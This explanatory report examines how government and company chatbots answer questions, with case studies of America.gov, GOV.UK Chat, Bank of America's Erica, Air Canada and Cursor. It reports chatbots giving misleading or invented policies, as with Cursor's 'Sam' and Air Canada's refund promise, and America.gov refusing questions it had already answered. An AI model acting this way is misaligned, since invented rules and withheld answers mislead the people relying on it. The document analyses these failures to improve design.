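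Quoting the law exactly could have corrected the answer about tips. Under Section 196-d of New York's Labor Law, an employer may not "demand or accept, directly or indirectly, any part of the gratuities" that an employee receives. The language is old-fashioned, but a restaurant owner would understand that it forbids taking workers' tips.

That only works if the system finds the ban. New York also lets some employers count tips toward the minimum wage, and a page about that rule would closely match a question about employers and tips. An owner who saw only a sentence such as "Employers may count tips toward the minimum wage" (an invented example) might conclude that keeping some of the tips was legal.

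The city kept the chatbot online after the report and strengthened its warnings, including one against treating answers as legal advice. That warning is little help to a business owner when the information is false. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot functionally unusable and said he would shut it down to save money.

### GOV.UK Chat and trust in an official site

Britain's Government Digital Service was more cautious with GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions using the government's main website. It tested the chatbot with about 1,000 invited users before offering it more widely, and published the findings in January 2024. Nearly 70% of users found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. But the developers judged the answers less accurate than GOV.UK needs, and found a few hallucinations.

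The 70% figure measures what users thought, so it isn't an accuracy rate. Some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted GOV.UK, so the official name made them less likely to check the answers. In November 2024 the service began a larger trial with up to 15,000 business users and added restrictions on what the chatbot could answer.

Official branding may also help errors spread. KFF's *AI in Health Care Moves Toward More Autonomous Roles* (2026) describes research suggesting that people are more willing to share false claims when they are attributed to authoritative sources. This risk applies to quotations as much as to rewrites, and perhaps more, since a quotation carries both the agency's name and its exact words.

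A government would accept these risks only if a chatbot did something its pages could not. Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026) reports a randomised trial with parents hesitant to vaccinate their children against human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cancer. Chatbots made the parents more likely to say they would vaccinate, but no more than standard written materials did. The trial measured only what parents said they would do. Chatbots may still be better at other tasks, such as finding the right form among thousands of pages.

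### How America.gov answers

The White House launched America.gov on 29 September 2026 as a single place to ask about federal services. The site promises "simple answers only from official government sources". According to *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026), the chatbot runs on Google's Gemini and on Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company. The public can't see the chatbot's instructions. The site may store an answer for up to two hours and reuse it.

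Legum (2026) explains in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* that at launch the chatbot could answer questions but not carry out tasks, because the agencies had not yet connected their services. A version due in early 2027 will let people complete applications and renewals, including enrolment in Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans. A wrong answer could then lead directly to a mistaken application.

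The chatbot seems to generate new answers rather than quote fixed passages. On launch day, reporters from two news agencies asked it about fraud in the 2020 election. One answer was that official sources "do not show that widespread fraud changed the 2020 presidential election outcome" (Kinnard, Rugaber and Weissert, *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements*, 2026). The other was that federal assessments "did not find fraud at a scale that changed the outcome" (The Straits Times, *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump*, 2026). Both answers are accurate, but a system that displayed fixed passages would probably have given the same sentence twice.

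The day after the America.gov chatbot launched, Gounder, a doctor and CBS News correspondent, published *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*. Gounder asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects, and it gave both right and wrong answers. Its health answers cited agencies run by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

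Correcting a wrong answer requires finding the cause of the error. The first step is to compare the answer with the page it cites. If they disagree, the model made a wording error. If they agree, the next step is to check the answer against the rest of the official material and independent evidence. A qualification that appears elsewhere on the site but not in the answer points to a selection error, and evidence that contradicts the cited page points to a bad source.

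Reporters published four answers, on vaccines and other subjects, that show how hard the sorting can be even when the answers are broadly right.

| Claim by President Trump | Chatbot's answer | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Grocery prices have come way down | Official prices "have not fallen sharply since January 2025" | Wording: prices had risen |
| Tens of thousands of farms and ranches went bankrupt under President Biden | There were 139 Chapter 12 farm bankruptcies in 2023 | Selection: one year and one type of bankruptcy |
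| The US requires 72 injections for children | The CDC only gives guidance, and combination vaccines mean fewer injections than diseases | Wording or source: ignores repeat doses |
| Trump was the first president to forgo a salary | Washington, Hoover and Kennedy did so earlier | Selection or source: Washington was paid |

Legum notes that the chatbot also supplied the grocery figures, so a careful reader could see the increase. The farm answer is incomplete because some farms use parts of bankruptcy law other than Chapter 12, the procedure for family farmers and fishermen. It still refutes the claim. Four years at the 2023 rate would give 4 × 139 = 556 Chapter 12 cases, and the other procedures would have to add many thousands to bring the total near Trump's.

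The vaccine answer is more likely to mislead. The chatbot reported that CDC materials described protection against 14 diseases before age two, then added that "combination vaccines mean fewer injections than the number of diseases covered". That is true of a single injection but can be false over a full course, because the usual American schedule has four injections against three diseases (diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough) before age two. A parent could wrongly expect fewer than 14 injections in total. If the sentence came from a CDC page, quoting it exactly would have given the parent the same idea.

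Quoting official text would not have fixed the salary answer either. In his first inaugural address, which the National Archives publishes, George Washington said that he "must decline" any share of the pay. Congress set a salary of $25,000 a year anyway, and he took it. The address is official and easy to find, so a chatbot could quote it exactly and still support the wrong answer.

### Answers that came and went

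During the launch event the chatbot began refusing questions that it had just answered. When Kinnard and colleagues asked again about the 2020 election, it replied that it couldn't answer "political questions". It gave the same response when they asked whether Trump had been impeached. By that afternoon it was refusing the question about grocery prices, according to Legum, and by the evening it was answering such questions again.

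The next morning, Lotz and an editor in New Jersey got refusals when they asked about the election, but a colleague in Arkansas got an answer. By the time the article appeared, Lotz was getting answers too.

The official election results and price data had not changed in those two days. Whoever writes the chatbot's instructions can therefore keep accurate information on an approved page from reaching the public without editing the page. Legum blamed the administration for the refusals. But David Nesting, a former federal technology official, told Lotz that they could have innocent causes. The two models may treat a borderline question differently, one model's answers may vary by chance, or the site may reuse a stored answer.

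Those causes would explain why colleagues got different answers at the same time. They don't explain as well why refusals on several subjects began during the launch event, which looks more like a change of instructions. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site. Lotz asked the General Services Administration, a federal agency, about the chatbot's restrictions, but it did not immediately reply.

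These refusals differ from abstention, because suitable passages existed and the chatbot had already used them. A government could show users the difference by giving its chatbot one message for when it finds no official page and another for when its rules forbid an answer. In the second case, the chatbot could still link to the page.

### A CDC page that changed its answer

On 19 November 2025 the CDC rewrote its web page on autism and vaccines. The old version appears in Purtill's *CDC replaces website on vaccines and autism with false and misleading statements*. Bloomberg Law's *CDC Breaks from Medical Consensus on Vaccine-Autism Link* and Axios (2025) describe the new one.

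| Part of the page | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Main statement | "there is no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder" | Research hasn't ruled out that infant vaccines lead to autism |
| Heading | "Vaccines do not cause autism" | The same words with an asterisk |
| Note to the heading | None | The heading remains because of an agreement with a Senate committee chair |
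| Earlier research | Studies have shown no link | "Studies supporting a link have been ignored by health authorities" |

The evidence strongly contradicts the health department's claim to Axios that the change reflected "gold standard, evidence-based science". Dozens of studies over three decades, including a very large Danish one from 2019, found no sign that vaccines cause autism, according to OrthoAtlanta's *Health Experts Alarmed After CDC Revises Autism Webpage*. The new main statement is a half-truth because no study can prove that an effect is exactly zero, only that it must be very small. "Hasn't ruled out" would therefore be literally true of almost any supposed cause.

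Suppose a parent asks an extractive system whether vaccines cause autism, and the system quotes this page. If it displays only the heading, the parent gets the right answer, but by luck. If it follows the advice from earlier sections and displays the heading with its note and the full paragraph below, the parent also gets the misleading claim. Careful selection protects readers only when the source is reliable.

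Other CDC pages, and some from the Food and Drug Administration, still said that there was no link, according to OrthoAtlanta. Because official pages contradicted each other, a system limited to them could give either answer, depending on which page its search ranked first. It would be better to show both passages with their dates and tell the reader that they conflict. A generative system might blend them into a claim such as "the evidence is mixed", which is false and supported by neither page.

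Limiting a system to official pages also excludes sources that could correct them, such as the Danish study or the advice of the American Academy of Pediatrics. The restriction makes good sense for fees, forms and deadlines. A government sets its own passport fees, for example, so its current fee page is nearly always right. But on scientific questions, such as whether a vaccine causes autism, a government can only report what researchers have found, so a deployer needs some outside check.

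Official sources may conflict even on a question that a government can settle. When Kinnard and colleagues asked about the Pentagon, the chatbot named the Department of Defense, although Trump had signed an order to rebrand it the Department of War. The deployer needs a rule for which document takes priority, such as ranking statutes above executive orders.

### An owner, a review date and a way to withdraw old text

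Approval is meaningful only if someone competent gives it, and an agency can publish a page on its official site without its experts' agreement. Kennedy told The New York Times that he had personally ordered the change to the autism page. The head of a coalition of current and former CDC staff, quoted in the health magazine POZ, said the agency's developmental disabilities group was not asked for input. The autism researcher Alycia Halladay told ABC17 News that no CDC scientist had vetted the text.

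Each approved page needs a named owner who knows the subject, and a record of who approved each version. In the September 2025 version of the CDC's *Hepatitis B Vaccine* (2024), the public data behind the page included the date of the last review, but the field for who maintained the page was empty. The CDC may well have recorded an owner elsewhere, but a chatbot reading the page could not have identified whom to ask.

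A page can also be out of date despite a recent review. In December 2025, less than three months after that review, the CDC stopped recommending the hepatitis B vaccine at birth for every newborn. A system that accepted any page reviewed within the past year would have kept using the September text.

A little arithmetic gives the scale of the problem. Suppose an agency has N pages, a share c of them becomes outdated each year at random times, and someone reviews every page at intervals of T years. An outdated page then waits T/2 years on average for its review, so the number of outdated pages at any moment is about

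N × c × T / 2

If a site has 10,000 pages, 5% become outdated each year and staff review every page annually, an average of 250 pages will be out of date at any time (10,000 × 0.05 × 1 / 2). Quarterly reviews would cut that to about 63 but take four times the work. If the people who change a rule had to report the change, and staff withdrew the old page within a day, only one or two pages would be out of date at a time (500 / 365 ≈ 1.4). These numbers are invented, but they suggest that requiring people to report changes would help more than frequent reviews. People also tend to ask about rules that have just changed, so 250 outdated pages in 10,000 could make far more than 2.5% of the answers wrong.

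Withdrawal has to reach every copy of the text, not just the web page:

1. The owner marks the old version as withdrawn and records the reason.
2. The software removes it from the search index, along with any plain-language version made from it.
3. The software deletes stored answers that used it. On America.gov, an answer could otherwise survive for up to two hours.
4. Until the owner approves a replacement, the chatbot abstains on that subject and gives a telephone number.

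The third step is easier with exact quotation. If each quotation carries its page and version numbers, the software can find every answer that contains the old text. A generative system can record which passages the model received but cannot reliably record which ones it used, so it has to delete every answer for which the model received the old passage.

A deployer outside government can also keep a version it trusts when the official page changes. Brown (2026), in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance*, reports that many pediatricians no longer feel able to send families to the CDC and that some write their own guidance. A clinic that does this no longer depends on a disputed page, but someone there has to notice when a vaccine is recalled or new evidence appears, and update the text.

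## Bank of America's Erica: fixed answers under financial rules

Since 2018, Bank of America has offered Erica, an assistant in its mobile app that chooses among prepared answers, as the scripted health chatbots did. A bank sets its own fees and interest rates, so its approved text about them is as reliable as a government's page about passport fees. Financial rules give banks some reasons to keep using prepared answers. But British regulators also expect banks to give customers information they can understand, and a word-for-word copy of a bank's terms may not do that.

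### How Erica chooses an answer

Executives described the design to reporters for American Banker's *How Bank of America's Erica does the work of 11,000 people* in January 2026. The software matches each request to an *intent*, the bank's word for a prepared answer or a fixed series of steps. Suppose a customer asks to send Jorge $20 for last week's lunch:

1. The software recognises a request for a payment through Zelle, an American payment service.
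2. It finds Jorge in the customer's contact list.
3. It fills in the amount and writes "Lunch last week" in the memo field.
4. It displays the details for the customer to confirm.

For an ordinary question, Erica often displays a list of common questions, and the customer picks the closest one. If none fits, Erica suggests related topics or offers to connect the customer with staff. Like Woebot's confirmation questions, the list lets people correct a selection error before they see an answer. It works only if they know what to ask. For example, someone who wants to know a savings rate has no reason to pick a question about when the rate ends.

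Erica has a library of more than 700 responses, according to Bank of America's *A Decade of AI Innovation* (2025), and the bank had updated the system over 75,000 times by August 2025. A library this small can serve millions of people because they mostly ask about routine matters such as recent transactions, account numbers, transfers and lost cards.

Fortune's *Inside Bank of America's build once AI strategy* (2026) reports that the bank built Erica on open-source language software such as BERT, a model that can classify text, and planned from the start to replace the models over time. A new model might choose a different answer to the same question, but it can't change the wording of the answers in the library.

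In January 2026 Erica did not use a large language model to answer customers. Hari Gopalkrishnan, the bank's chief technology officer, told American Banker that such a model would be expensive and unnecessary for short requests. He also thought the best models, which he said avoided hallucinations 98% of the time, were still wrong too often for a bank. In July the bank added generative AI through EricaAssist, a separate tool for customer service staff, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of America Equips Customer Service Reps With Gen AI* (2026).

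### What the 98% success rate measures

Bank of America (2026) reported in October that Erica helps more than 24.2 million clients and has had 3.8 billion interactions since 2018, a total that grows by nearly 200 million each quarter. Many of these interactions involve no question from the client. When the total passed 3 billion in August 2025, the bank also counted more than 1.7 billion alerts and suggestions that Erica had sent unprompted, such as a warning that a customer's balance was falling.

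The bank also stated in 2025 that more than 98% of users find the information they need. Forrester's *A Peek At Bank Of America's AI Playbook* calls the 98% a "containment rate", which is normally the share of enquiries that a chatbot handles without passing them to a person. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many answers are correct, since it would also include customers who give up or who leave satisfied with a wrong answer.

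CashPro Chat, the bank's version of Erica for business clients, has a containment rate of only about 43%. Business clients may ask harder questions, or the bank may count containment differently. To measure correctness, the bank would need specialists to review a random sample of conversations and judge whether each answer fitted the customer's situation. The sample would need to include customers who never complained, since people rarely complain about a mistake they haven't noticed.

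Gopalkrishnan's objection to a 2% error rate is easier to understand at this scale. Erica has about two million interactions a day, and customers start by typing a question about 40% of the time. If each of those counts as one interaction and 2% of the answers were wrong, the bank would give

2,000,000 × 0.40 × 0.02 = 16,000

wrong answers a day. Fixed answers don't reduce this number to zero, because the software or the customer can still choose the wrong one. By the bank's own figure, up to 2% of users don't find what they need. However, people who know that they have no answer can ask a member of staff, which makes this failure less dangerous than a believable mistake.

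### Generated answers for staff

American Banker reported in January 2026 that U.S. banks with assistants based on large language models were not yet offering them to customers, because of the risk of errors. The closest comparison with Erica is therefore the generated text that Bank of America gives its employees.

About 23,000 representatives a month use Ask Merrill, a version of Erica for the bank's investment business, Merrill. It has about 10,000 prepared answers, which the bank reviews at least once a year. Some answers are long, such as a six-page presentation on how to handle a dead client's account, so the bank was testing whether a model could write a short answer to the representative's specific question. A person would still review and approve the content.

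If that approval comes before anyone uses the answer, the model is only helping to draft approved text. The safeguard is weaker if the representative has to check the answer during a call, because few people can compare a summary against six pages while a grieving relative waits.

EricaAssist has that weakness. It summarises guidance for employees while they talk to customers, and more than 18,000 of them use it, according to Bank of America (2026). The employee decides what to tell the customer and can catch obvious mistakes, but would probably miss a plausible wrong number.

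It is unclear from the published results how well this works. Calls to the centre that supports Merrill's representatives fell by about 38% over six years, while use of Ask Merrill rose by 39%. Most of that period came before the test of generated answers, and fewer calls don't prove that the answers were right.

### Tests of generated financial answers

Tests of public chatbots give some idea of what can go wrong when a model writes about money. In September 2025 the British consumer organisation Which? asked six AI tools 40 questions about money, law, health and consumer rights. Its experts gave the tools overall scores from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity.

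The researchers put a deliberate mistake in one question, which asked how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance". An ISA is a British tax-free savings or investment account, and the allowance was £20,000. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot both gave advice without correcting the figure, so a customer who followed the advice could have broken the tax rules.

In 2026 Which? tested the free versions of five AI tools on 15 common personal finance questions. Accuracy scores ranged from 58% for ChatGPT and Perplexity to 67% for Google's Gemini. When the researchers asked for the best savings rates, ChatGPT named a product that didn't exist and Copilot quoted inaccurate rates.

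The experts marked the accuracy of each answer out of 20, so these scores are not error rates. A tool could score 67% by being wholly wrong on a third of the questions or slightly wrong on all of them. The overall scores also include marks for qualities such as clarity and suitable warnings. Google objected that 15 questions were too few to be representative, and OpenAI said that ChatGPT gave it different results with web search turned on.

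The tools also had to search the whole web, whereas a bank can limit its system to its own current documents. That would prevent some of the errors but not all.

| Error in the Which? tests | Could a bank's own system make it? |
|---|---|
| Social media posts and a paid advertisement among the sources | No, if it uses only the bank's pages |
| American rules in answers for British users | No, if its pages cover one country |
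| Tax rates that had changed in October 2024 | Yes, if the bank forgets to update a page |
| A savings product that doesn't exist | Less likely, but a model can still mix up two real products |
| Failure to notice the wrong ISA allowance | Yes, because the mistake is in the customer's question |

The legal systems that Das and colleagues tested are a closer guide, since they too answered from a fixed set of official texts. If a bank's answers contained three claims each, and each claim independently had the same 1.5% chance of lacking support as in their best GDPR result, the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim would be

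1 − 0.985³ ≈ 4.4%

This is more than twice the rate that Gopalkrishnan rejected. An unsupported claim isn't always false, and a newer model working from simple account terms might do much better. The bank would have to test its own system to find out.

### A savings rate without its conditions

Prepared answers can also mislead customers about money. Here are the invented terms of a British savings account:

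> This account pays 5.00% interest a year for the first 6 months on the first £5,000 of your balance. After 6 months, and on any money above £5,000, the rate is 1.00% a year.

A customer with £20,000 asks what the account pays, and the system displays only the first sentence. The customer expects to earn this much in a year:

£20,000 × 0.05 = £1,000

If the bank pays all the interest at the end of the year, the customer actually receives:

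- First 6 months, on the first £5,000: £5,000 × 0.05 × 0.5 = £125
- First 6 months, on the other £15,000: £15,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 = £75
- Last 6 months, on everything: £20,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 = £100

The total is £300, an effective rate of 1.5%. Every word of the quotation was exact, but the customer gets £700 less than expected.

The next table shows the effect of each of the two missing conditions separately, assuming that a customer who learns of either condition also learns about the 1% rate.

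| What the customer reads | Expected interest | Actual interest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 5% rate only | £1,000 | £300 | £700 |
| The rate and its expiry date | £600 | £300 | £300 |
| The rate and the balance limit | £400 | £300 | £100 |
| All the terms | £300 | £300 | £0 |

The balance limit matters most to this customer. It doesn't affect a customer with £4,000, who is below it, but that customer would expect £200 in interest and receive £120 because the rate expires. The essential condition therefore depends on the customer's balance, and a system that selects sentences by their similarity to the question doesn't account for that.

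The bank never took the £700 from the customer, so it is a disappointment rather than a loss. The customer's actual loss depends on what they would otherwise have done. If another bank offered 3% on the whole balance, they could have earned £600 there, so the incomplete quotation cost them £300.

If the three sentences were linked, as suggested for the medicine leaflet, the software would display them together. Linking them is easy in this example, but real terms may put the rate in a table, the limit in a footnote and the expiry date on another page.

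### Approval under FINRA's rules

FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory organisation, has a rule against this kind of omission. *2210. Communications with the Public* forbids firms to omit a "material fact or qualification" if the omission would make a communication misleading in its context. The rule covers brokers such as Merrill, so it would apply to a similar half-truth about an investment but not to one about an ordinary bank savings account.

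Rule 2210 also determines who has to check a message before investors see it:

- A **retail communication** reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. A *principal*, a qualified supervisor at the firm, must approve it before use. The rule makes exceptions, including for messages that neither recommend an investment nor promote the firm's products or services.
- **Correspondence** reaches 25 or fewer retail investors within 30 days. The firm must supervise and review it, but a principal doesn't have to approve each message in advance.

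Prepared answers suit the approval requirement well. Erica offers Merrill's clients guidance on nearly 50 investment topics. A principal could read 50 prepared answers in a day or two, but nobody could read hundreds of thousands of new replies every day before they reach customers.

But the definitions can also lead to lighter checks on generated text, even though it is riskier. A fixed answer that promotes a fund to 10,000 customers needs a principal's approval. If a model writes a different answer for each customer, each answer reaches one person and could count as correspondence, which needs no advance approval.

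FINRA acknowledges that the approval requirement is hard to apply to AI. Its *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (July 2026) proposed letting firms decide which retail communications need approval before use, based on factors such as the product's complexity and whether the message seems tailored to one person. The ban on misleading omissions would stay, and firms would remain responsible for everything they send, whether a person or a model wrote it. The comment period ended on 11 September 2026. If FINRA adopts the change, brokers will have one less reason to prefer prepared text.

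The notice also includes figures on how well approval works. Firms must have a principal approve a communication before they file it with FINRA, yet FINRA's staff still found many that broke the rules between 2023 and 2025:

| Filed with FINRA | Communications | Broke the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Before first use | 4,501 | 24% |
| After first use | 172,898 | 10% |

New firms account for most of the failures in the first row. They filed 1,295 communications in their first year, and 889 (69%) broke the rules. These were mostly promotional materials, not chatbot answers, and the figures don't show how serious the faults were. Still, about one approved communication in ten failed a second check.

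In *GenAI*, part of its 2026 guidance, FINRA says that firms using generative AI should consider testing a model's accuracy before use, storing prompts and answers, recording which version of the model produced each answer, and having people check the output regularly. These measures help a firm find and correct mistakes, but usually after a customer has read them. FINRA found that firms have so far used generative AI mainly for internal work, above all to summarise documents and extract information from them.

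Quoting approved text may not be enough to satisfy Rule 2210. Firms must also give explanations that suit their audience, and they may put information in a footnote only if that would not hinder an investor's understanding.

### British rules on understanding

Under section 21 of Britain's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a business may communicate a financial promotion only if it is an authorised firm, an authorised firm has approved the content, or an exemption applies. A bank is authorised, so it doesn't need another firm's approval, but it is still responsible for what its chatbot tells customers. This is another reason to use text that staff can check in advance.

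The *Consumer Duty*, a set of rules from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), goes further because one of its required outcomes is that customers understand what a firm tells them. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes good practice and areas for improvement* (2026), the FCA published examples of good and poor practice on 13 March 2026 that create no new requirements but that firms should use to assess their own approach.

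Forvis Mazars' *FCA consumer understanding* lists good practices including calculators, summaries, and tests of whether customers understand eligibility criteria and limitations. Firms should also measure comprehension, not just compliance, sentiment or activity. A containment rate like Erica's would not be enough for a British bank, because it measures only activity.

These expectations make it hard to justify quoting dense terms without help. The full terms of the invented savings account are accurate and fairly plain, but the customer with £20,000 has to do three multiplications and an addition to find out that the account will pay £300. Many people will remember only the 5%. Plainer wording can help, as it did with the finance texts Guidroz and colleagues tested, but the customer would still have to do the arithmetic.

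Britain's *targeted support* regime, which took effect on 6 April 2026, moves even further from quoting approved text. It lets firms make recommendations designed for groups of consumers instead of assessing each person, as A&O Shearman's *FCA's new targeted support regime snapshot* explains. It covers pensions and investments, and firms need special permission to offer it. Lovegrove's *FCA confirms targeted support framework under PS25/22* places it between general guidance and regulated financial advice.

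A hypothetical pension provider might define a group of customers over 50 who pay in too little for a moderate retirement income, and suggest that they increase their contributions. It couldn't make that suggestion by quoting the pension's terms, because they describe how the product works, not what a particular group should do.

The regime doesn't require generated text, however. According to *FCA's guidance on targeted support in consumer segment design* (Yeager, 2026), firms have to define the groups in advance. They can therefore also write and test a recommendation for each group in advance. With four yes-or-no characteristics, a firm would need at most 16 recommendations, far fewer than the number of texts in Erica's library. Firms must also make the limits of the support clear, and Yeager suggests telling customers what information the firm has not considered. A firm could include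 a fixed sentence such as "We have not looked at your debts" every time, whereas a model might leave it out.

A bank could treat the savings account in the same way, by preparing an answer with gaps for the numbers:

> If you keep £[balance] in this account for a year, you will earn £[interest]. The 5% rate ends after 6 months and applies only to your first £5,000.

Staff approve the wording and the formula once. The software then fills in the numbers, as Erica does for a payment to Jorge, and the customer with £20,000 sees "£300". The answer gives customers a figure they would otherwise have to work out from the terms, without a language model writing any of it. The bank has to test the formula as carefully as the wording, especially for balances just above and below £5,000, because one mistake would give many customers the wrong amount.

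## Air Canada's chatbot: when a system restates company policy

The customer with the savings account expected £700 too much because of an incomplete quotation. In November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger a similar false expectation, and the passenger took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. The tribunal's decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), is probably the best-known ruling against a company for its chatbot's mistake.

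### What the passenger read

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who "have already travelled" could still apply for the lower fare "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued" by filling in a refund form.

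In that reply, the words "bereavement fares" linked to a page on the airline's site. According to the page, the policy did not cover requests made after travel was complete, so the chatbot's answer contradicted the page.

Moffatt also telephoned the airline that day. An employee said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way (all amounts in this case are in Canadian dollars), but there is no evidence that they discussed claiming it afterwards. Moffatt paid full price for a flight the next day and later for the return. Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November and exchanged emails with the airline until February. An Air Canada representative then admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

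### The test for negligent misrepresentation

*Negligent misrepresentation* can occur when a seller does not take reasonable care to make its statements accurate and not misleading. A claimant has to prove five things, and the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, found that Moffatt had proved all five.

| What the claimant must prove | Finding |
|---|---|
| The company owed the customer a duty of care | Yes, because Air Canada was selling a service to a consumer |
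| Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | Yes, because the airline did not allow claims after travel |
| It made the statement negligently | Yes, because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate |
| The customer reasonably relied on the statement | Yes, because customers can't know which part of a website is wrong |
| The reliance caused a loss | Yes, because Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare |

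Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

The airline also pointed out that the page the chatbot linked to was correct. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but did not submit them, so the case leaves open whether such terms could protect a company.

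Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the tickets would have cost at the reduced fare. With $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees, the total was $812.02. The damages should have been $20 higher, because two sums in the decision are off by $10 each. The prices Moffatt paid add up to $1,640.36, not $1,630.36, and the reduced outbound ticket comes to $464.23, not $474.23.

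Moffatt could enforce the order against Air Canada, but the tribunal's decisions do not bind courts. Business Law Today noted that the ruling "is not a court decision". Hedley (2024), in a message to an academic mailing list titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and Rivers decided the case from documents without a hearing.

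### How the chatbot may have produced its answer

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so the decision does not establish how the chatbot produced the answer. People often call the answer a hallucination, but two facts suggest, but do not prove, that it was a prepared reply. Moffatt used the chatbot almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when companies commonly gave their chatbots prepared replies. The airline's representative also said that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, which is easiest to do with a fixed reply.

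Whether exact quotation would have prevented the error depends on how the chatbot's reply was produced. If a language model introduced the error by rewording the policy page, quoting the page exactly would have prevented it. If an employee had written the reply in advance, the approved text itself was wrong, and quoting it exactly would have repeated the mistake.

Rivers held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or in a chatbot, so the cause of the error did not affect liability. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a commentary on Barry Sookman's legal website, describes the ruling as a small step from earlier law, which dealt with pre-programmed tools.

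### Four possible answers to Moffatt

The decision only summarises the airline's page, so here is an invented policy with the same effect:

> We offer reduced fares if a member of your immediate family has died. You cannot claim a reduced fare after you have completed your travel.

| Answer | What Moffatt would probably have done | Would the claim have succeeded? |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's actual answer | Paid the full fare and applied later | Yes |
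| Both sentences of the policy | Asked for the reduced fare before flying | Probably not, because the answer is accurate |
| The first sentence only | Either asked how to get the fare, or booked and asked later | Uncertain, because the sentence is true but may mislead |
| A link to the policy and nothing else | Opened the page or asked on the telephone | Probably not, because the chatbot would have made no false statement |

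The full quotation is the most likely to have changed what Moffatt did. Moffatt spoke to the airline by phone that day and could have asked for the reduced fare then. The shortened quotation would have removed the false promise of a 90-day period, but someone in a hurry might still have assumed the airline would refund the difference.

If the chatbot had given only a link, the legal outcome would have been more likely to change than Moffatt's behaviour. Its answer did include the link, but the law firm Lerners reports that Moffatt did not read the linked page, although this is not in the decision. People have little reason to open a link when they already have an answer. With only a link, Moffatt would have had a reason to open it, but someone booking a flight for the next day could easily miss one sentence on a long page.

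Even the full quotation might not have settled Moffatt's case. Moffatt applied on 17 November, after the outbound flight but a day before the return, so it is unclear whether the travel was already "completed", and the decision does not discuss this. Like the survey respondent who had bought a lamp, Moffatt would have needed the term defined. A generated answer such as "Ask for the reduced fare before your first flight" would have been clearer, if the airline meant that.

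### Cursor's invented login policy

In April 2025 Cursor, an AI tool for programmers made by Anysphere, began logging some users out when they switched devices. Those who emailed customer support got a reply from "Sam", a chatbot. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Sam called the logouts "expected behavior" under a new login policy. eWeek reported that the chatbot described "one device per subscription as a core security feature".

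Cursor had no such policy. Its co-founder Michael Truell apologised and blamed a bug in how the software managed logins, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*. The AI Incident Database records that some users had reportedly cancelled their subscriptions by then.

The Air Canada chatbot could have quoted a correct page, but Cursor's chatbot had no passage to quote, because companies don't write policies to explain bugs they don't know about. An extractive system could not have invented the rule, but it might have displayed the nearest match, such as a paragraph about account security, and users could have drawn the same wrong conclusion. The language models in Demir's legal test often made this kind of mistake, choosing a court's holding even when the right one was missing.

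The system should have abstained, for example by writing, "I can't find a policy that limits you to one device, so I've passed your report to an engineer." This would also have helped the company, because several such reports in a day would have pointed to a bug. Instead, users received an invented policy as an explanation, and the engineers had nothing to investigate.

### A field test of scripted and generated support

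Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, compared a scripted chatbot with a generative one in a field experiment at the company T-Tech. The scripted chatbot followed 20 predefined scenarios. In the generative one, a language model looked up company rules and customer records, then wrote its own answers. For eight days, the researchers randomly assigned customers with questions about a referral programme to one or the other. Each system handled more than 17,500 conversations. Trained reviewers then assessed 747 interactions without knowing which system had produced them.

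| | Scripted | Generative |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations closed without a human operator | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Interactions with at least one error | 25.9% | 9.3% |
| Interactions with an action unrelated to the customer's needs | 17.1% | 1.5% |
| Interactions with advice unrelated to the customer's needs | 4.4% | 6.6% |
| Repeat contact within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Average satisfaction rating | 4.45 | 4.38 |

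The scripted chatbot made nearly three times as many errors, mostly by doing things the customer had not asked for. Woebot's script had a similar weakness, often misunderstanding what users meant. The differences in unrelated advice and satisfaction were not statistically significant.

In a separate review of 722 generative interactions, 0.7% contained a critical error (95% interval 0.3–1.6%). Stoianov and colleagues give no such figure for the scripted chatbot, so we cannot tell from the experiment which system made more serious mistakes. After the launch, reviewers found errors of any kind in 12.07% of 13,615 consultations. The researchers worked for the company, and the system could look up information but not change an account.

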